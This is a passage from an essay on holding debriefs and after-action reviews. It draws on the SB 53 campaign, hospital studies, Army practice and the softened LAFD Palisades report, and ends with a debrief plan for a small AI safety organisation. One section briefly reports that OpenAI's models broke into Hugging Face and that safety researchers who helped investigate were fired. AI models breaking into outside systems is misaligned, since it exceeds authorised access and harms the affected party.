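The two-day limit is tight because legislatures move quickly near a deadline. Wiener amended SB 53 on September 5, 2025, and the committee heard it on September 11. A debrief two weeks after the amendments would have come too late to influence the hearing. The answers about concessions should go into a running log, which will later be the best evidence of what each concession achieved.

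**Campaigns should book the fuller session before anyone knows the outcome.** Newsom had until October 15 to act on SB 53, so a campaign could have scheduled 90 minutes for the following week, whatever he decided. A colleague should do a 20-minute interview with anyone who is leaving before the session. In the session, the group corrects the timeline, compares the result with its forecasts, and lists at least three explanations with the evidence for and against each. It then sorts its lessons into fixes and hypotheses. "We never got the governor's objections while we could still amend the bill" points to a fix. "Liability can't pass in California" is a hypothesis, even though Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that liability "didn't fly". The team should meet again briefly a year later, since a defeat may have had effects that nobody could see at the time.

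**Each organization should meet alone before the coalition does.** Staff won't discuss their own mistakes, or an ally's, in front of the ally. The two meetings also have different jobs:

| | One organization | Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| When | Within a week of the outcome | Two or three weeks later |
| Facilitator | A colleague from another project | Someone who works for none of the members |
| Main topics | Staff time, messages, its own decisions, how it worked with allies | The shared timeline, who decided what, who could speak for everyone |
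| Leave out | Nothing relevant | Who deserves the credit |
| Record | Fuller notes for a few readers | One page that every member has approved |

The coalition should begin by asking what each member wanted, because the answers may differ more than people expect. Astral Codex Ten reports that Economic Security California Action joined the SB 1047 effort with a proposal for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. SB 53 kept CalCompute but dropped liability and audits. One member could therefore see SB 53 as a clear win and another as a painful compromise, and they would draw different lessons from it.

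Individual interviews are sometimes a better format than a group meeting. In the 2006 immigration campaign, the coalition was divided while it backed the Senate compromise, and the evaluators thought individual interviews would get franker answers. Later, when the coalition was on the defensive and more united, they thought a group session was suitable. This is one coalition's experience, but it makes sense. If members are still angry with each other, a neutral person should interview them separately and bring back only the points that several of them raised.

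**The team should agree beforehand on what to write down.** The notes should contain dates, decisions, concessions, and actions with owners. They shouldn't record who said what, or guesses about a politician's motives. Astral Codex Ten's post called Newsom "dull and venal", but writing that would have been risky for the sponsors, who needed his signature a year later. A team can discuss motives aloud when it has to, and then write down something it can act on, such as "Ask the governor's office for its objections by July 1." A short factual record also does less harm if it leaks.

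Someone has to keep the concession log where the next campaign will find it. Two of SB 1047's three co-sponsors also sponsored SB 53, but the Secure AI Project replaced the third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. A newcomer can read SB 1047's amendments on the legislature's website, but would need the log to learn why the sponsors agreed to them.

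## What keeps teams from debriefing and what can be done about it

Many teams rarely debrief, even though most people who attend debriefs seem to value them. For *Implementation of Paediatric Life Support Recommendations*, Markel, Lück and colleagues (2026) surveyed 750 pediatric doctors in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Of those who had recently attended a debrief after an emergency, 91 percent found it helpful, but 48 percent of the doctors surveyed said their teams rarely or never held one. Dislike of debriefs probably isn't the main obstacle, although doctors who avoid them may think less of them than those who attend.

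Hospitals have studied the obstacles more than anyone else, so much of the evidence comes from them.

### Time and exhaustion

Markel and colleagues blame a lack of time rather than reluctance, though they don't report asking the doctors why debriefs didn't happen. For *Clinical team debriefing post-critical events* (2024), Imperio, Ireland and colleagues surveyed American trainees in medicine, nursing and respiratory therapy, and did ask about obstacles. Of the 126 who had attended a cardiac arrest, 35 percent had a debrief after the most recent arrest, and 52 percent had never had a debrief. The highest-ranked obstacles were a lack of time and waiting for someone more senior to start.

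The debriefs that did happen had a median length of six minutes, so Imperio and colleagues call it a misconception that debriefing takes too long. Their argument is only partly convincing, because busy teams may hold only the debriefs they can finish quickly. The trainees also rated the mental effort of their latest cardiac arrest case at about 6 out of 9, so people may already be tired if they debrief straight afterwards.

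The obvious remedy is to schedule a short session before the work starts. Two hospital programs tried something like this, with very different results.

The first was in Newcastle, England, where neurosurgeons had operated on the wrong side of a patient six times in 2006. *Side errors in neurosurgery and human factors training* (Mitchell and Dale, 2015) describes how the department introduced a check just before the first cut. Eighteen months later, it had another error. A senior surgeon noticed, stopped the operation before anyone opened the skull, and held a debrief immediately. The team learned that both the nurse and the operating surgeon had to stop and think to tell left from right, and that the anesthetist hadn't personally checked the site.

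The department then gave all 125 operating staff a day of training, which recommended a team briefing before each day's operations and a debrief at the end. The share of operating days with a briefing rose to about 90 percent. The share with a debrief peaked at 50 percent and fell to zero within six months. Staff explained that they finished work at different times, and that a debrief seemed less urgent than a briefing because it was about long-term improvement. It could also keep them from going home on time.

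The second program ran in two emergency departments in Liège, Belgium, during the first wave of COVID-19. *Development and implementation of an end-of-shift clinical debriefing method for emergency departments* (Servotte, Welch-Horan and colleagues, 2020) reports that the teams held 163 of 187 possible debriefs over eight weeks, with a median length of ten minutes. They still held 14 of 23 in the busiest week, when the departments treated 713 suspected or confirmed cases, and they held all 55 in the last two weeks.

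Several differences could explain why Liège did better. Its teams debriefed at the end of a shared shift. A facilitator from outside the team led each session, usually by phone or video call, so teams didn't have to wait for a senior doctor to start it. Nine of the 24 missed debriefs were missed because staff couldn't get to a conference room, so the program soon came to rely on smartphone video calls. Managers also acted on what they heard, starting daily briefings and setting up a website when staff said they couldn't find the current COVID-19 protocols.

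But eight weeks is a short trial, and Newcastle's debriefs might also have looked promising if the department had stopped counting after a few weeks. The pandemic gave people an unusually good reason to share what they had learned. The program also depended heavily on one facilitator, who led 142 of the 163 sessions, according to *Debriefing and Organizational Lessons Learned*.

These two cases suggest that a team should set a time for the debrief and name someone to start it, with a deputy ready. If people finish at different times, the team could debrief at the start of the next day. Mitchell and Dale mention that other surgical units have tried writing problems in a book as they arise and discussing them later. Newcastle could have reviewed such a book for five minutes at its well-attended morning briefings. Nobody there tested this, but it would suit a research team whose members keep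 different hours.

### Paperwork

A ten-minute debrief is much less attractive if someone has to spend the afternoon writing it up. In April 2018 the US Army began cutting requirements on brigades and smaller units. *Army Directive 2018-07 (Prioritizing Efforts-Readiness and Lethality)* (2018) explains that required activities took time that soldiers could have spent preparing for combat.

Army Times (2018) reports that one of the cuts, effective June 26, dropped the requirement for commanders to take part in research by the Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects lessons and shares them across the Army. The same series of memos reduced corrosion-control training and ended the compulsory safety talk before weekends. The U.S. Army's *Army Lessons Learned Program* (2022) describes the change more broadly, as freeing commanders of brigades and smaller units from the lessons-learned process.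 Headquarters can still order reports on particular exercises and deployments, and some larger commands have to encourage their units to submit a report within 90 days.

The Army kept the AAR but separated the discussion, which helps the unit, from the report, which mainly helps others. Its stated reason was a general one about time, so the change doesn't show that the reports were useless.

Some lessons, such as the need for obstetrics training in Haiti, have to reach the rest of the Army, and dropping reports makes that harder. A sensible compromise is for a team to write down only its changes, with their owners and dates, and to write a fuller report when a particular person outside the team needs one. The Army's experience makes this plausible, but none of these documents shows whether units held better AARs after the change in reporting, or whether other units missed lessons they needed.

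### Blame and careers

People also avoid debriefs because they expect to be judged. Portuguese anesthesiologists surveyed for *Practice of debriefing of critical events* mentioned fear of their peers' judgment, along with a lack of time and trained facilitators. In interviews for *Transfer of clinical debriefing from simulation to practice*, some hospital doctors said that debriefing had negative associations because teams did it only when something had gone wrong. One thought teams should debrief regularly, however well or badly they believed things had gone. This is easy to try, and an invitation to a routine debrief doesn't imply that anyone is in trouble.

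Routine alone won't help if people think they could lose their jobs for what they say. Grande and Kolbe (2026) warn in *How team debriefings can transform anaesthesia culture* that blame makes people defensive and less open. This is the main argument for separating learning from discipline. If the Newcastle nurse could have been dismissed for mentioning a difficulty with telling left from right, the nurse would have had good reason to hide it, and the department would have known less about why its check had failed.

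The objection is that this protects people who should answer for harm. A patient's family may reasonably want to know whether a surgeon was reckless, and "we are here to learn" can become an excuse for never finding out. After news broke that the Los Angeles Fire Department had softened its own report on the Palisades fire, Councilwoman Monica Rodriguez similarly complained that internal reviews overseen by political appointees make accountability "optional" (Office of Councilwoman Monica Rodriguez, *Councilwoman Rodriguez Responds to Los Angeles Times Reporting on LAFD After-Action Report*).

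An organization can answer much of this objection by also holding a separate investigation, in which different people collect evidence from records and interviews. Investigators can still use the records after a debrief, so nobody can escape an investigation by confessing in the debrief. Fitzgerald, Knight and Valji (2024) similarly advise in *Enhancing your practice* that a debrief be kept separate from a formal root cause analysis, though concerns raised in the debrief can prompt such an analysis. The facilitator therefore has to explain at the start of the debrief what might be passed on.

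Police reviews don't always separate learning from discipline. *How to Conduct an After Action Review* (Zeunik, Iwashita and colleagues, 2020) describes police shooting reviews that look for changes in policy, training, supervision and discipline together. An officer would be unwise to speak as freely in such a review as in a debrief meant only for learning.

A drawback of separation is that sometimes the only evidence against a person will be what they said in the debrief, and the organization will have to leave it unused or break its promise. It can limit this problem by listing exceptions beforehand, such as deliberate harm, falsified records and harassment. "Poor performance" shouldn't be on the list, because almost any mistake could qualify.

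Removing names from debrief notes offers only limited protection. In Liège, the facilitator anonymized comments before sending them to managers. But when staff said that a junior doctor seemed unprepared to lead emergency calls outside the hospital, the facilitator phoned the director of that service, who could probably have identified the doctor. The managers provided training, added an experienced nurse to the team and arranged more backup by phone. In a small organization, a supportive response like this will do more for candor than anonymous notes.

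The argument for separating learning from discipline is strong, but none of these sources compares teams that do this with teams that don't.

### Public image

The Los Angeles case shows what can happen when a review also has to protect an organization's reputation. The Palisades fire killed 12 people in January 2025. The city's fire department published its after-action report on October 8, and about an hour later its author, Battalion Chief Kenneth Cook, refused to endorse it. Tchekmedyian and Pringle, in *‘Highly unprofessional': LAFD wildfire after-action report author rejects final draft*, report that Cook said deletions had altered some of his conclusions. The Los Angeles Times obtained seven drafts through a public records request and found these changes, among others:

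| Earlier draft | Published report |
|---|---|
| The decision not to call in and position all available crews "did not align" with policy | The number of crews positioned in advance "went above and beyond" the standard plan |
| A section on "failures" | A section on "primary challenges" |
| Crews and leaders had violated national guidelines for avoiding firefighter deaths and injuries | Removed |
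| Some crews waited more than an hour for an assignment | Removed |

In January 2026 the new fire chief, Jaime Moore, confirmed that staff had edited several drafts of the Palisades Fire report to soften the language and reduce criticism of the department's leaders. He said this happened before his appointment but did not say who was responsible (Goldberg, 2026, *LAFD chief admits Palisades Fire report was softened to protect leadership*).

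The mayor's role is disputed. Fox LA's *Bass' office denies altering Palisades Fire after-action report* describes a Los Angeles Times story in which two unnamed sources said Mayor Karen Bass wanted key findings removed or softened. Her office says she only asked the department to check the report's accuracy on matters such as the weather and the budget, and that she and her staff changed nothing. The Washington Examiner's *Official Palisades fire report edited by LA mayor to soften criticism* reports that the president of the fire commission, citing the interim chief at the time, said the mayor had asked for "refinements". These sources establish that the department's report was softened, but not that the mayor ordered it.

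There is also good evidence that the department worried about its image. In July 2025 it formed a "crisis management workgroup", and an assistant chief wrote that a unified response would let the department "create our own narrative". KFI AM 640's *LAFD Sought to Protect Bass in Wake of Palisades After-Action Report* (2026) describes a plan to "minimize tough Q&A" by asking for closed-door briefings. Concern about image probably influenced the edits, though this evidence doesn't prove why anyone made a particular one.

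The edits also made the report less useful for learning. The draft's lesson was to call in more crews before extreme winds. A commander who read only the published version would conclude that the department had already done more than its plan required.

An organization can reduce this risk by having the reviewers settle the findings before communications staff see them. Anyone who later wants to change a finding should give evidence that it is wrong, and the finding's author should be able to attach a dissent. A private organization can keep its debrief notes internal and publish a short summary, which may leave things out but shouldn't reverse a conclusion. A public agency that has failed to prevent deaths owes people a much fuller account.

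An outside investigation is another safeguard. Firehouse's *LAFD Admits Operational Missteps at Historic Wildfires Following Investigation* (2026) reports that the department accepted responsibility for "the decisions that were ours" after an outside institute investigated the fires. The investigation may have made that admission easier, but the department also had a new chief, who had already admitted some failings in January.

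### Legal exposure

Cook also mentions lawsuits in his email. He accepted that the department had to address possible liability and change some sections in consultation with the city's lawyers, but he objected to the result. Both legal caution and concern about image therefore seem to have influenced the report.

US aviation has rules designed to reduce this problem. Zeunik and colleagues quote a federal regulation under which the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes to find facts, not to determine blame or liability. Pilots can also report hazards and their own mistakes to a confidential NASA system. The Federal Aviation Administration can't use those reports to penalize them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. In healthcare, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps certain analyses out of most lawsuits if a hospital prepares them for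 a federally listed patient safety organization. The law doesn't cover patients' ordinary medical records, so a hospital can't hide basic facts by discussing them in a protected meeting.

These protections come from laws and regulations, which a team can't create for itself. A manager at an AI safety nonprofit can promise not to use debrief notes in an appraisal, but if someone sues, a court may still make the organization hand them over.

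The legal risk is small for ordinary work, because people seldom sue over a late experiment or a badly run workshop. If someone has been hurt, or a lawsuit is likely, the organization should talk to a lawyer before the debrief. It may still be able to fix the immediate danger that day and discuss the causes once it has advice. The notes should leave out guesses about who was negligent. Nobody should delete notes when a lawsuit seems likely, because deleting them could cause far more trouble than the notes themselves.

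### Secrecy, a small field and the feeling that there is no time

AI safety teams face all these obstacles, and for some, the details they most need to discuss may also be secret. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

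OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why they were fired. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the incident. He said talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

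OpenAI hasn't published enough detail for an outsider to judge whether the researchers broke its rules. The researchers also said they feared that communications about their dismissals had chilled the company's culture of open disagreement. That fear is reasonable, but it doesn't show how other employees now behave. It is somewhat more credible given an earlier complaint by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who Fortune (2024) reported had described a "chilling effect" on staff trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI.

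Colleagues could become more cautious whichever account is right. If someone loses a job after talking to an outside reviewer, and their colleagues don't know exactly which action broke the rules, the safest choice is to share less with every reviewer. A company has legitimate secrets to protect, including security weaknesses that attackers could use, so it should tell staff in writing what they can share with a particular reviewer, who can approve anything else, and how quickly that person will answer. This wouldn't settle a dispute about motives, but it would make accidental violations less likely and a pretext for dismissal easier to spot.

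AI safety is also a small field, so an outside facilitator may later review a participant's grant application or interview them for a job. This gives participants a reason to be guarded, as grantees have when they report to the people who will decide on their next grant. Teams can choose a facilitator from another specialty or from outside AI safety, since asking "What did you expect to happen?" doesn't require expertise in language models. For technical questions, they can bring in an expert for part of the discussion. These precautions are untested, and a well-connected facilitator whom everyone trusts may still be better than a stranger.

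Finally, people who expect dangerous AI systems soon may feel that they don't have time for debriefs. Debriefs do take time away from experiments, and if deadlines are real, some should be postponed. But believing that time is short is also a reason to avoid repeating mistakes. The Liège teams held most of their debriefs even in the worst week of the first wave. If an AI safety team can't find ten minutes in a month, the obstacle is probably something other than time, such as nobody being responsible for starting the discussion.

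### A program for ten people

A ten-person organization can try debriefing for three months without hiring anyone or buying software. It should choose one or two kinds of work that it repeats, such as running experiments, assessing applications or briefing officials. One person coordinates and another acts as deputy. Before the first debrief, the director and the coordinator write a one-page agreement:

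- The notes record facts, decisions and actions, and leave out who said what.
- Managers won't use what people say in a debrief in appraisals or decisions about pay or contracts.
- The exceptions are deliberate harm, falsified records, harassment and anything the law requires the organization to report.
- One named person decides what outsiders may see, and answers requests within two working days.

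In an organization this small, the director will often be in the room and can't forget what people say. If the director can't honestly make the second promise, it is better to make a narrower one.

The coordinator then books six debriefs, one every two weeks, for the roughly five people who did the work. The first two should cover work that went normally, and at least one of the others should cover a clear success. The team ends each debrief by choosing one change, an owner and a date, and starts the next debrief by checking what happened to that change.

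| Task | Person-hours over three months |
|---|---|
| Write the agreement and choose the work to review (two people, one hour) | 2 |
| Prepare a short timeline for each debrief (30 minutes each) | 3 |
| Hold six 20-minute debriefs with five people | 10 |
| Record changes and remind their owners (15 minutes per debrief) | 1.5 |
| Review the program together (ten people, 30 minutes) | 5 |
| **Total** | **21.5** |

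If each person works 160 hours a month, this is less than half a percent of the organization's time, not counting the work of making the changes.

At the review in month three, the group should look at the calendar and the list of changes before anyone gives an opinion, because people can enjoy debriefs that change nothing. These signs are suggestions, not validated measures:

| Sign that it is working | Sign that it has become a ritual |
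|---|---|
| At least five of the six debriefs took place, including one in a busy week | The team cancels whenever a deadline is near |
| At least three changes are in use, and one has visibly saved time or prevented a repeated error | The same problem comes back with the same action next to it |
| Someone learned a fact that wasn't in the timeline | The coordinator could have written the notes before the meeting |
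| A junior person questioned one of the director's decisions, and something came of it | Everyone says it went fine, or looks at the director first |
| People have dropped a change that didn't work | The list of checks only gets longer |
| Someone asked for an extra debrief | People come only because it is on the calendar |

In Liège, staff asked for two debriefs after night shifts, which the program didn't normally cover. A request like that is better evidence of a debrief's value than a high satisfaction score, because people have to give up some of their own time to attend.

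If the signs are mixed, the organization should fix the particular fault instead of adding another form. A team that keeps canceling debriefs can try a different time or have someone else start the session. If the team meets but nothing changes, it should finish or drop its old actions before adding new ones. If people attend but say little, someone they trust should ask them privately what they expect to happen if they speak. If none of this helps after another three months, the team should stop holding regular debriefs and hold one only when someone can name a decision that it might change.
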